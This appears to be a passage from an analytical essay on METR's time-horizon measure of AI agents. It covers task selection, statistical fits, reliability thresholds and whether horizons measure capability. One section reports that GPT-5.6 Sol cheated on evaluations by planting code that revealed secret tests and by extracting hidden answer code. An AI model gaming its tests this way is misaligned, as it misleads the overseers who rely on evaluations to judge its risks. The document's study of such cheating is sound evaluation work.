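This rule excludes tasks that current models already complete and tasks that look out of reach for years. Removing the first kind makes the suite harder for AI than a random selection of tasks of the same length, and the effect should be greatest for short and medium tasks, since models can already do many of them. Removing the second kind makes the suite easier, and this effect should be greatest for long tasks.

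Whether the rule raises or lowers a model's horizon therefore depends on where in the range the model falls. The effect on the slope is easier to predict. If medium tasks are harder than usual for their length and long ones are easier, 2023 models will look worse than they were and 2026 models will look better, so the trend will be too steep. The switch from TH1 to TH1.1 shifted the horizons in this way, but this may be a coincidence, since the added tasks had arrived too late for the original study.

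The tasks lasting a few seconds are an exception. METR wrote them to measure models that were already several years old, so the tasks did not have to be too hard for current models. They fix the early end of the trend, and METR notes that the slope is almost the same whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

### Tasks that companies can train on

METR's suite consists of tasks that a program can score, which makes the results easy to collect and hard to dispute. Any such task could also serve as a training problem, so the suite resembles the tasks companies use for reinforcement learning. METR concludes that, to avoid overestimating how well models do on real work, it would have to build more realistic tasks than AI companies do for training, which is hard.

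As a measure of software work in general, the horizon is too high, because models have had more practice on work with a clear test of success than on work without one. Its slope is also too steep from about 2024, when companies began to train much more heavily on work with such tests. If the horizon is only supposed to measure performance on checkable software tasks, the improvement is real and there is no bias to correct. That improvement may or may not carry over to messier work or work that requires judgment.

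At the end of 2025, shash42 objected in *How to game the METR plot* that TH1 had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range where most of the best models' horizons fell that year. Many of these tasks were cybersecurity contests or machine learning problems. The full tasks are mostly private, but the paper on HCAST describes the subject of each one. A company could therefore generate similar problems, or buy them from a contractor, and train its next model on them. It might do so without considering METR's chart, since AI companies want their models to be good at programming and machine learning anyway.

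With so few tasks, one or two additional successes can noticeably lengthen a horizon. The mix of subjects can also shorten it. The fitted curve put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at just under an hour, although the model completed around 60% of the TH1 tasks lasting one to two hours. It completed none of those lasting two to four hours, but there were only about six, mostly cybersecurity contests. shash42 suspected that Anthropic had avoided training the model in cybersecurity because of the potential for misuse. If so, the horizon partly reflects a decision about one subject. Having few tasks mainly adds random error to the curve's level. Training on tasks similar to those in the benchmark raises both the level and the slope, because it lengthens the horizons of recent models without changing those of earlier ones.

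METR argues that the claim of exponential growth rests on six years of data and similar trends in other sets of tasks, not only on 14 tasks. This is a good defence of the long-run trend. Even if training on similar tasks had made the horizon of Opus 4.5 four times too long, an error of two doublings, the average doubling time since GPT-2 would be only 18% longer. Targeted training could not plausibly account for growth of several thousandfold.

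It is a weaker defence of the recent trend, which forecasters now tend to quote. Removing the same two doublings from the growth between GPT-4o and Opus 4.5 lengthens the doubling time from three months to 4.5 months. Earlier data can't show whether that happened, because it predates the change in training. Trends on other benchmarks can't settle it either if a program scores them, since companies can also train on problems that a program can score.

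### Models that METR has not measured

The chart also leaves out some models, and METR tells readers not to treat it as a complete record of the most capable ones. Each evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, with about six runs per task and human review of suspicious results. METR cannot do this for every release, so it tends to prioritize evaluations that help assess the risks of AI acting autonomously. After the May update, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a horizon.

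A missing model has little effect on the slope if its horizon would have been close to the trend line, and none if it would not have set a record, because METR leaves such models out of the fit. The slope becomes biased when METR is more likely to omit a model because its horizon is unusually long or short. Saturation could cause such omissions, because METR publishes a horizon only when it has an estimate it considers reliable, and the strongest models' horizons are the hardest to estimate. If some of these models are omitted while somewhat weaker ones stay in, the chart will show too low a level for the best models and too shallow a recent slope. This would partly offset the effects of task choice, which mostly make the trend too steep.

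The chart shows only public models, but companies use stronger ones internally before releasing them. METR's Frontier Risk Report for February and March 2026, as summarised by Metavert, put the best public horizon at about 12 hours and that of the companies' internal models at probably 16 hours or more. A steady delay between internal use and release lowers the trend without changing its slope. If companies start holding models back for longer, the public trend will flatten even if internal progress continues at the same pace.

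### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of cheating

In June 2026, METR published the results of testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on TH1.1, reporting more detected cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. METR (2026) defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. On some tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to score it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

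The model's horizon depends almost entirely on what METR does with these runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | more than 270 hours | not reported |

Under the usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out. If cheating counts as success, its time horizon is more than four and a half doublings longer, which is over 16 months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

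Counting a run in which the model cheats as a failure can make the horizon too short, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for finding a fault in the test, which takes some skill but not the skill the task was meant to measure. Excluding such runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that provide the most information about a strong model. That is why the interval for the 71-hour estimate extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

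The usual rule also depends on METR noticing the cheating. METR searches for suspicious runs by hand, with keywords and with language models, and several people then review the runs it finds. According to Metavert, the Frontier Risk Report found that at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on TH1.1 tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. If reviewers missed cheating on that scale, a model that honestly completed half of the tasks at some length would appear to complete about 60%. This would nearly double the measured horizon of a model with a success curve as flat as Opus 4.6's.

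Cheating affects the slope as well as the level if newer models do it more often or more skilfully. Cheating that METR misses then makes the trend too steep, while counting detected cheating as failure may make it too shallow. METR thinks that the instructions in the scaffold and the exact wording of the tasks can also change how much a model cheats, so two groups running the same model on the same tasks could get different horizons.

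METR still had to judge the risks of GPT-5.6 Sol, because that was the purpose of the evaluation. It concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

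Using the trend this way is reasonable when direct measurement fails. But it means METR's judgment of GPT-5.6 Sol cannot count as new evidence for the trend, and the same is true of its judgment that Claude Mythos 5 was roughly on trend.

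## How much does the required success rate matter?

At its 50% horizon a model fails half the time, and few users would accept that. METR chose 50% because it is the easiest rate to estimate, but the same success curve gives a horizon for any other rate. If q is the required success rate and t_q is the task length at which a model reaches it, then

q = 1 / (1 + (t_q/h)^b)

Taking the reciprocal of both sides and subtracting 1 gives (1 − q)/q = (t_q/h)^b, and solving for t_q gives

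t_q = h × ((1 − q)/q)^(1/b)

For a success rate of 80% the fraction (1 − q)/q is 1/4, and for 99% it is 1/99. If b is 0.8, the exponent is 1.25, which makes the 80% horizon about a sixth of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon about 1/300 of it. For a model with a two-hour horizon, the formula gives these task lengths:

| Required success rate | b = 0.6 | b = 0.8 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
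| 80% | 12 minutes | 21 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 90% | 3 minutes | 8 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 95% | 53 seconds | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 99% | 3 seconds | 23 seconds | 73 seconds |

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The ratio of 5.5 between them corresponds to a b of about 0.8.

Other models have quite different slopes, which greatly affects their horizons at high success rates. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted METR's TH1.1 data and got a 50% horizon of 218 minutes for Gemini 3 Pro, with b close to 1, and 664 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, with b close to 0.6. The formula then gives 80% horizons of 55 minutes for Gemini 3 Pro and 68 minutes for Opus 4.6. At 99%, Opus 4.6's horizon is about 20 seconds, a seventh of Gemini 3 Pro's two and a quarter minutes, even though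 its 50% horizon is three times as long.

Opus 4.6's curve is flat partly because of a few careless failures on short tasks, so the flatness doesn't show that it is the less dependable model. When METR counted those failures as successes, the 50% horizon got shorter, but the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

Errors in the human times also push the two horizons in opposite directions. If METR has recorded a six-hour task as taking one hour, a model's failure on it counts as a failure on a one-hour task, which lowers the 80% horizon. METR roughly estimates that removing such errors would raise 80% horizons by about 20%, though it could not rule out any increase from zero to 50%. For Opus 4.6, switching between reasonable ways of fitting the curve changed the 80% horizon by a factor of two and the 50% horizon by a factor of 1.5.

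The 80% horizon is read from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon. METR points out that a curve with two adjustable numbers cannot fit high and low success rates independently. A model that improves on long tasks it completes only a fifth of the time can therefore get a shorter 80% horizon, because the new successes flatten the whole curve.

### Do all the horizons double together?

If every model has the same b, each t_q is a fixed fraction of h. The 80% and 99% horizons then double exactly as often as the 50% horizon, and requiring a higher success rate lowers the trend line without changing its slope. METR reports that the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, and expects the true trend at higher success rates to be similar too.

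The data provide little support for that expectation at success rates above 80%, although it is reasonable. In Zhao's fits, b falls from 0.9 for o3 to 0.6 for Opus 4.6. Between those two models, the 50% horizon grows 3.5-fold, the 80% horizon grows only 1.7-fold, and the 99% horizon shrinks by more than two thirds. METR's fit uses the same slope for every model, so all three horizons necessarily grow by the same factor. It is still unclear whether the length of tasks that models complete almost without fail is doubling every few months, which matters for any job where a failure has serious consequences.

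### Why nobody has measured a 99% horizon

The 99% figures above are all extrapolations. The fit depends mostly on tasks that a model sometimes fails, and the formula extends the curve to tasks that the model almost never fails.

A small change in assumptions can greatly change the horizon at high success rates. METR tried capping the curve at a 99.5% success rate, however short the task, because some research on human reliability suggests that people fail between one in 200 and one in 100 trivial tasks. With a b of 0.8, this ceiling shortens the 80% horizon by about 3%, but the 99% horizon by more than half. If the ceiling were below 99%, there would be no 99% horizon.

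METR estimates that measuring the horizon directly would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. A model that fails 1% of tasks has about a 5% chance of passing 300 in a row, so a perfect score on 300 tasks is just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. TH1.1 has 228 tasks across all lengths, and METR counts only 31 that last eight hours or more. A perfect score on those 31 would still be compatible with a 9% failure rate on such tasks.

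Running each task more times would not make up for having too few tasks, because repeated attempts at a task tend to have the same result. A narrow set of tasks could also leave out the kinds the model would fail in actual use.

The tasks must also be almost free of faults. If 2% of them are impossible because of a broken test or a missing file, even a perfect model scores 98%, and the estimated 99% horizon of every model is zero. METR removed or revised 68 of its 170 original tasks when it built TH1.1, so keeping faults well below 1% would be difficult. The 99% horizons of current models are probably short, so many of the tasks would have to be very short. METR says it is harder to design such tasks and to get reliable human times for them.

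### Coin flips and solved tasks

A model with a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks might have an even chance on every such task, or it might always complete half of them and never complete the other half. Both cases give the same point on the success curve, and so the same horizon.

METR's data lie between these extremes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The same tendency appears across 26 AIs, for which Fithian found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases.

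What a user gains from retrying depends on this split. The table compares the two extremes with GPT-5's split into thirds, assuming that each of its mixed tasks is an even coin flip:

| | One run succeeds | At least one of four succeeds | All four succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task is a coin flip | 50% | 94% | 6% |
| Half the tasks always solved, half never | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5's thirds | 50% | 65% | 35% |

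If each attempt were an independent coin flip, a user who can recognise a correct result would get one nearly every time from four attempts. With GPT-5's split, three extra attempts raise the chance of success only from 50% to 65%. Most failures are on tasks that the model fails repeatedly, so changing the instructions, trying another model or giving the task to a person makes more sense than retrying. If the user can't tell a correct result from a wrong one, extra attempts help little in either case.

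The same consistency makes a trial run more informative. Under GPT-5's split, a model that has completed a task once has an 83% chance of completing it again, and one that has failed has a 17% chance on the next try. If each attempt were a coin flip, both figures would be 50%. So someone who needs the same kind of file converted every month can learn a lot from the first few attempts, if the files are alike. Someone with a single new task has no earlier attempts to learn from and knows only the 50% average for tasks of that length.

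With a b of 0.8, the formula gives GPT-5 a 99% horizon of about 26 seconds. GPT-5 may still be reliable on some longer tasks, since it succeeded in every run on a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is the length at which the model has a 99% chance of completing a randomly chosen task, so it depends on the tasks that are hardest for the model. However, succeeding every time in a handful of runs is weak evidence of 99% reliability, because a model with a 90% chance of completing a task would succeed in six runs out of six more than half the time.

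Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, whose work Zhao summarises, measured how much the 50% horizon shrinks when a model must succeed on all four runs of a task. Averaged over the models, it shrank by a factor of 2.33 on TH1 and 2.39 on TH1.1. If models solved each task either always or never, the requirement would make no difference. If every task of a given length had the same chance of success, a model would need an 84% chance on each run to have a 50% chance of succeeding on all four. With a b of 0.8, that would shorten the horizon by a factor of eight. A two-hour horizon would then fall to 15 minutes, compared with about 51 minutes using the measured factor.

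### The typical task and the average over tasks

Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty, so "80% success at this length" is ambiguous. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* separates two meanings. The typical horizon is the length at which a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a randomly chosen task of that length, which could be much easier or harder than average.

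Suppose a model has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty, 97% on an easier one of the same length and 35% on a harder one. If the three kinds are equally common, its average success rate is 71%. The hard tasks lower the average by more than the easy ones raise it, because success cannot go above 100%. When the chance on a task of average difficulty is 50%, the gains and losses cancel out (88%, 50% and 12% average 50%), so the two horizons are equal at a required rate of 50% and differ more as it rises.

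Moss found that METR's tasks varied very widely in difficulty, and that the typical and marginal horizons at 80% success differed by roughly a factor of ten or more. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical 80% horizon was 21 minutes and the marginal one was 0.8 minutes. METR's original figure was about 15 minutes. Moss interpreted METR's numbers as typical horizons and concluded that they overstated what models could do with 80% reliability by about an order of magnitude.

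Thomas Kwa of METR replied in the comments that METR's figure is closer to the marginal horizon. METR fits its curve to all runs on all tasks, including the unusually hard ones, so the spread in difficulty is already in the data and makes the curve flatter. Moss then withdrew the claim that METR had computed a typical horizon, but doubted that it had computed a marginal one either.

Moss's marginal horizons were much shorter than METR's. Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar model, also with the marginal definition, but got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for the best recent models. Barry suspected that the difference came from the tasks whose human times are only estimates. Moss's model treats errors in those estimates as real differences in difficulty, so it overestimates the spread in difficulty, which shortens the marginal horizon. Barry measured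 the spread only on tasks that people had completed.

The marginal horizon is the right one for a user who picks a task knowing only how long it would take a person. But two careful models of nearly the same data give very different 80% marginal horizons, one far below METR's figure and the other twice that figure. An 80% horizon reported without its method is therefore much less informative than a 50% horizon, which is the same whether typical or marginal.

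### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

METR's logistic curve does not rest on any theory about how agents fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve that does come with a theory. In this model an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of the task, where the minutes are those a human would need. Success then declines exponentially with length:

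p(t) = (1/2)^(t/h)

An agent with a constant failure rate and a two-hour 50% horizon completes half of two-hour tasks, a quarter of four-hour tasks and an eighth of six-hour tasks. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, a web version of the paper, compares this to radioactive decay, with the 50% horizon as the agent's half-life. The proposed explanation is that a task is a series of steps, and failing any one of them ends the attempt. The failure rate is constant if the steps are about equally risky and longer tasks just have more of them.

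Solving for t gives t_q = h × log₂(1/q). The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it, because a 99% chance of success on each of 69 consecutive stretches gives about a 50% chance of completing them all. Compared with METR's curve with a b of 0.8, the constant-rate model predicts higher success rates on tasks shorter than the 50% horizon and lower rates on longer ones. For an eight-hour task and a two-hour 50% horizon, it predicts a 6% chance of success, while METR's curve predicts 25%.

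In January 2026, Hamilton asked whether failure rates stay constant over a long task. Hamilton drew an analogy with large animals, which have many more cells than small ones but seem to have evolved better ways to suppress the errors that cause cancer. Hamilton fitted the Weibull curve, which survival researchers use when a risk may change over time. It adds one number, the shape k, to the constant-rate model. The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. With a k of 0.6, each doubling of the time into a task lowers the rate by about a quarter.

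In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord gave up the constant failure rate because every model Hamilton fitted had a k below 1. Ord noted that most of the agents had a k of about 0.6, which had changed little as models improved. The other number in the curve had changed instead, lowering the failure rate by the same factor throughout a task. The human baseliners had a k of about 0.37, so a human with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

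The three curves give quite different results away from 50%. For a two-hour horizon:

| Success rate | METR's curve, b = 0.8 | Constant failure rate | Weibull curve, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31 hours | 6.6 hours | 15 hours |
| 80% | 21 minutes | 39 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 90% | 8 minutes | 18 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 23 seconds | 1 minute 44 seconds | 6 seconds |

METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but not by enough to choose between them. With these illustrative slopes, their 99% horizons differ by a factor of about 4, while Ord reports a factor of 20. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he considers it more plausible before seeing the data, and he regards the 99% horizon as deeply uncertain.

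### What the curve cannot show

The fits with a k below 1 describe how success varies from short tasks to long ones. They do not imply that an agent's failure rate falls as it works on a single task, because the tasks differ in difficulty.

Suppose that half of the tasks at every length are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of eight hours. The failure rate is constant on each task. The average success rates are then:

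| Human time of the task | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 50% | 96% | 73% |
| 1 hour | 25% | 92% | 58% |
| 2 hours | 6% | 84% | 45% |
| 4 hours | less than 1% | 71% | 36% |
| 8 hours | about 0% | 50% | 25% |

From the averages alone, the agent would seem to fail 27% of its attempts in the first half hour, but only about 4% of the remaining ones in each half hour between four and eight hours. It seems to improve because almost all of the long tasks it completes are easy ones. The averages are also close to METR's curve for a two-hour horizon with a b of 0.8, which falls from 75% at 30 minutes to 25% at eight hours. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

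Zhao proved this point formally in November 2026. In Zhao's model, each task has its own difficulty, which multiplies the failure rate by the same factor throughout the task, and all tasks share a Weibull shape k, which sets how the failure rate changes as a task goes on. Any k of at least b can produce a METR curve with slope b, and no smaller k can. A slope of 0.8 is therefore consistent with a failure rate that falls slightly within each task (k between 0.8 and 1), stays constant, or rises, however steeply. Similarly, the shape of a fitted Weibull curve is only a lower limit on the k within a task.

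So however much data METR collects, the success curve can never rule out a rising failure rate, though it can rule out a steeply falling one. It can rule out a constant or falling rate only if b is above 1, which means the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes is less than a fifth of its 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so its failure rate could be rising, constant or falling. When Zhao simulated agents with a constant failure rate on tasks of varying difficulty, the standard Weibull fit gave a k of 0.53, lower than the value of about 0.6 that had persuaded Ord.

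### What repeated runs add

Zhao's second result uses METR's repeated runs of the same task. In the model, the chance of completing a task of length t is exp(−Z(t/s)^k), where Z is the task's difficulty and s sets the overall scale. If two runs are independent given the task, the chance that both succeed is exp(−2Z(t/s)^k). This equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task with the same Z that is 2^(1/k) times as long. The equality holds for every Z, so it also holds on average over tasks, whatever their mix of difficulties. The 50% horizon for two successes is therefore the single-run 50% horizon divided by 2^(1/k).

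With a constant failure rate, the length at which two runs both succeed half the time is exactly half the horizon, or 60 minutes for a model with a two-hour horizon. It would be 50 minutes with a k of 0.8 and 85 minutes with a k of 2. High agreement between runs suggests a larger k, because it shows that tasks vary a lot in difficulty. That variation alone would make the average curve very flat, so for the measured curve to be as steep as it is, success on each individual task must drop sharply with length.

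The four-run horizon is shorter by a factor of 4^(1/k), so a constant failure rate (k = 1) would make it four times shorter. Merlet Echavarría's factor of 2.33 corresponds to a k of about 1.6, which would mean a rising failure rate.

Zhao then estimated 1/k for each model from METR's published runs. A value above 1 means the failure rate falls within a task, and a value below 1 means it rises. No model had a 95% interval entirely above 1 in any of the main analyses. The data therefore provide no evidence that failure rates fall within tasks, but they don't rule it out.

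Evidence for a rising rate is stronger in TH1 than in TH1.1. Runs that METR launched together might agree because the same server problem affected all of them, which would look like a rising rate. Zhao therefore also ran a comparison limited to runs from batches started at different times. All five TH1 models with horizons above 100 minutes had intervals entirely below 1. GPT-5's estimate was 0.30, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.54. In TH1.1, only five of the ten strongest models had enough separate batches for the comparison, and three of those had intervals entirely below 1. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 0.28 to 1.05.

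The results also depend on how METR obtained the human times. Nine of the ten strongest models had intervals below 1 with all the TH1.1 tasks and all pairs of runs, but none did with only the tasks that baseliners had completed. Random errors in the human times should hide a rising rate rather than create one, so they do not obviously explain why the result disappears on the better-measured tasks. The mix of tasks may differ between the two groups, but Zhao has not established the cause.

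The method also assumes that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones, and that it changes smoothly with length. Fithian found that tasks of two to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AIs, which casts doubt on the second assumption. Dropping tasks shorter than eight minutes, which removes much of that range, changed the results little. The intervals were below 1 for four of the five strongest models in TH1 and nine of ten in TH1.1.

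Even a firm estimate of k would not show how the risk of failure changes during a task, because METR never observes one task at two lengths. Interpreting k that way requires assuming that the first hour of an eight-hour task is like a complete one-hour task. Under that assumption, a k above 1 means that agents become more likely to fail as they go, perhaps because early mistakes accumulate. Otherwise, it could mean that difficulty for an AI rises faster than the time a human needs, so that an eight-hour task is more than eight times as risky as a one-hour task, with the extra risk present from the first minute.

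How the failure rate changes during a task doesn't matter to someone who only wants the chance that a model completes a random task of a given length, since METR's curve estimates that chance directly in the range where it has data. It does matter to someone supervising an agent that is four hours into an eight-hour task. If the failure rate falls as the task goes on, the agent has probably passed the stage where it was most likely to fail. If mistakes accumulate, the second half needs closer checking than the first.

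Telling these apart would require an experiment in which agents attempt the same task many times at each of several lengths. Zhao suggests cutting a long task off at successive points and scoring each part, and deliberately inserting errors to see whether agents recover.

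## Is a model with twice the horizon twice as capable?

A model with a four-hour horizon is not necessarily twice as capable as one with a two-hour horizon, even though four hours is twice as long as two. Similarly, a day at 20°C is not twice as warm as a day at 10°C. Whether "twice" is meaningful depends on the kind of scale being used.

### Order, distance and ratio

The psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens sorted scales by the comparisons they support, and *S. S. Stevens Revisited* gives examples of each kind. An ordinal scale only ranks things. Geologists rank minerals on the Mohs scale, for example, by checking which ones scratch which. A mineral at 8 is harder than one at 4, but the scale doesn't measure how much harder.

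On an interval scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts, so warming from 10 to 20°C is the same rise as warming from 20 to 30°C. But the zero is a convention, so ratios change with the choice of scale. *Measurement and Measurement Theory* compares a day at 90°F with one at 45°F. The ratio is 2 in Fahrenheit but about 4.5 in Celsius, where the two days are at 32.2 and 7.2 degrees.

A ratio scale also has a true zero, as length, counts and temperature in kelvin do. Ten metres is twice as long as five metres, and the ratio is the same in feet. Better instruments can sometimes turn an ordering into a ratio scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* mention several later hardness tests, such as the Vickers test, that did this for minerals.

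Minutes have a true zero, so the time horizon is a ratio scale for human time. Lewis argues that it is not a ratio scale for capability, and that no existing measure of AI is. Inferring capability from a test score takes two steps, first from the score to whatever the test measures, and then from that to what people care about. A pupil who gets six questions out of ten right is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but nobody would say the first pupil is 50% better.

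Sometimes both steps work. Someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, because speed over a short distance is more or less what "fast" means. But a footballer who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at football, because speed, although it has a ratio scale, is only one of many things that make a good player. Lewis thinks the horizon has the same problem.

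### Six points per doubling

Each model also has a raw score on METR's suite, the share of tasks it completes. Lewis plotted the logarithm of the horizon against this score and got nearly a straight line, with each doubling of the horizon corresponding to about six percentage points. On that line, going from a score of 50% to 70% takes about 3.3 doublings, which makes the horizon ten times as long. Lewis doubts that an engineer who completed 70% of the tasks would be ten times as capable as one who completed 50%.

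The range of METR's tasks roughly explains the six points. The tasks run from about one second to 30 hours, which is just under 17 doublings. If each doubling contained the same number of tasks, a model whose horizon doubled would complete about another 6% of the suite. The real spread is slightly uneven, and Lewis found a small bend at a score of about 25%, where tasks of a few seconds give way to longer ones.

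The exponential trend is still a discovery about AI. METR could have found that the time a task takes humans barely predicts whether models succeed at it, and then no choice of tasks would have produced a sensible horizon. Lewis accepts this, but suggests that the exponential trend comes from how human time relates to difficulty.

An adult who knows the multiplication tables can recall an answer much faster than a child can work it out. The same adult might need weeks with the textbooks to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics could do quickly. These times differ by a factor of many thousands, but few people would describe the differences in ability that way. Psychologists often model completion times with an equation of the form

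log(time) = difficulty − ability

plus some random variation. Adding one unit of difficulty then multiplies everyone's time by the same factor, and adding one unit of ability divides it by that factor. METR's data fit this pattern reasonably well. METR found that baseliners' times for the same task vary by multiples, with 80% of attempts within about a factor of three of the task's estimated true length.

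One reason for such a pattern is that complex tasks contain simpler ones. A shopping trip consists of a drive, the shopping and a drive back. If each level of complexity combines three tasks from the level below, the time a human needs triples with every level, and a task ten levels up takes 59,000 times as long.

Researchers can also use a task's difficulty to estimate how long it would take a person. *BRIDGE* (2026) infers difficulty from models' results and converts it into human time, so new benchmarks don't each need a new study with human volunteers.

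If the time humans need to complete a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, a model whose ability improves by the same amount every year will have an exponentially growing horizon.

### If capability were proportional to the horizon

Lewis argues that people don't really believe capability is proportional to horizon, using two successive Claude models as an example. Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719 minutes. The increase of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon. If capability were proportional to horizon, the little more than two months between these releases would have brought a larger advance than all earlier progress in AI, including the first neural networks, language models and reasoning models.

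Lewis admits that this may be an unfair example, since Opus 4.6 was above the trend and its horizon is very uncertain. On the 80% horizon, the step to Opus 4.6 is only 40% as large as all earlier progress combined. But the step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 also exceeds all the progress before it, at both success rates, and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 30 times as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

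When a quantity doubles at regular intervals, each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the most recent four months would always add more than all earlier growth.

Changing the unit or the zero point doesn't change the ratio between two steps in capability. If capability equals m times the horizon plus c, for constants m and c, that ratio stays the same, as it does when converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The ratio changes only if capability is a nonlinear function of the horizon. On a logarithmic scale, the horizon grew by 13.1 doublings between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5, and by 1.3 doublings between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The last step is then about a tenth as large as the progress before it, which is much easier to believe than the linear result.

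Someone could instead accept the strange result and conclude that our intuition is wrong. People perceive brightness and loudness on a roughly logarithmic scale, and they may perceive capability the same way. Lewis replies that the same rule would then have to apply to people. A child who goes from times tables to a doctorate in mathematics would have become better by many orders of magnitude. "A hundred times better" would also be a much less impressive claim than it sounds, since an AI could be that much better than the average physicist and still be nowhere near discovering general relativity in 1915.

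### The straighter line of the ECI

The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen in a much straighter line than the horizon, so it looks like a natural candidate for the true scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method behind it. They gave each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and assumed that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

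In the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Each benchmark also has a slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty but different slopes. Going from an expected score of 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles.

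Ho and colleagues fitted C, D and a to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They did not use release dates in the fit, so the nearly straight rise over time is an empirical result, like the exponential growth of the horizon.

Benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero or unit. The predicted scores stay the same if we add ten to every C and D, which leaves each difference C − D unchanged, or if we double every C and D and halve every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero and its slope to one. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. GPT-5 scores 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on this scale, but 35% to 46% higher on the original one, depending on the version of Claude. Neither percentage is meaningful, because both depend on an arbitrary zero.

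Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the ECI scale as linear, meaning that, in theory, going from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as going from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points.

Lewis objects that even this equality comes from the choice of curve. On a benchmark with a slope of one, the logistic curve puts a score of 27% one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, 50% level with it, and 88% two units above it. The step from 50% to 88% therefore counts as twice the step from 27% to 50%. A different S-shaped curve would give different distances, and the data give little basis for choosing between them. When Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the fit was almost identical, with an R² of 0.868 compared with 0.864.

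Switching curves mostly affects small gaps between neighbouring models. The assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape matters more. Lewis points out that if each benchmark can have its own shape, the scores determine only the order of the models, and any stretching or squeezing of the scale fits the scores equally well.

Ho and colleagues found that, on the index, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was possibly twice the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although many people had been less impressed by the later advance. They suggested that frequent releases had made the later gap feel smaller, or that sparse data had distorted the earlier one. Lewis argues that the size of these gaps comes from the modelling assumptions, so there was never a good reason to expect them to match people's impressions.

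The index and the horizon also turn out to carry much the same information. For models with both measurements, Ho and colleagues fitted

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

with an R² of 0.85. By this formula, the horizon doubles whenever C rises by about 0.19. On today's scale that is about five points, according to Epoch AI's estimate when it launched the index. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, which the formula converts into a horizon that grows 7.6-fold. The same progress is a straight line in ECI points and an exponential in minutes. A reader commenting on Lewis's essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, made a similar point, that the two measures express the same thing in different units.

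### How small gains become doublings

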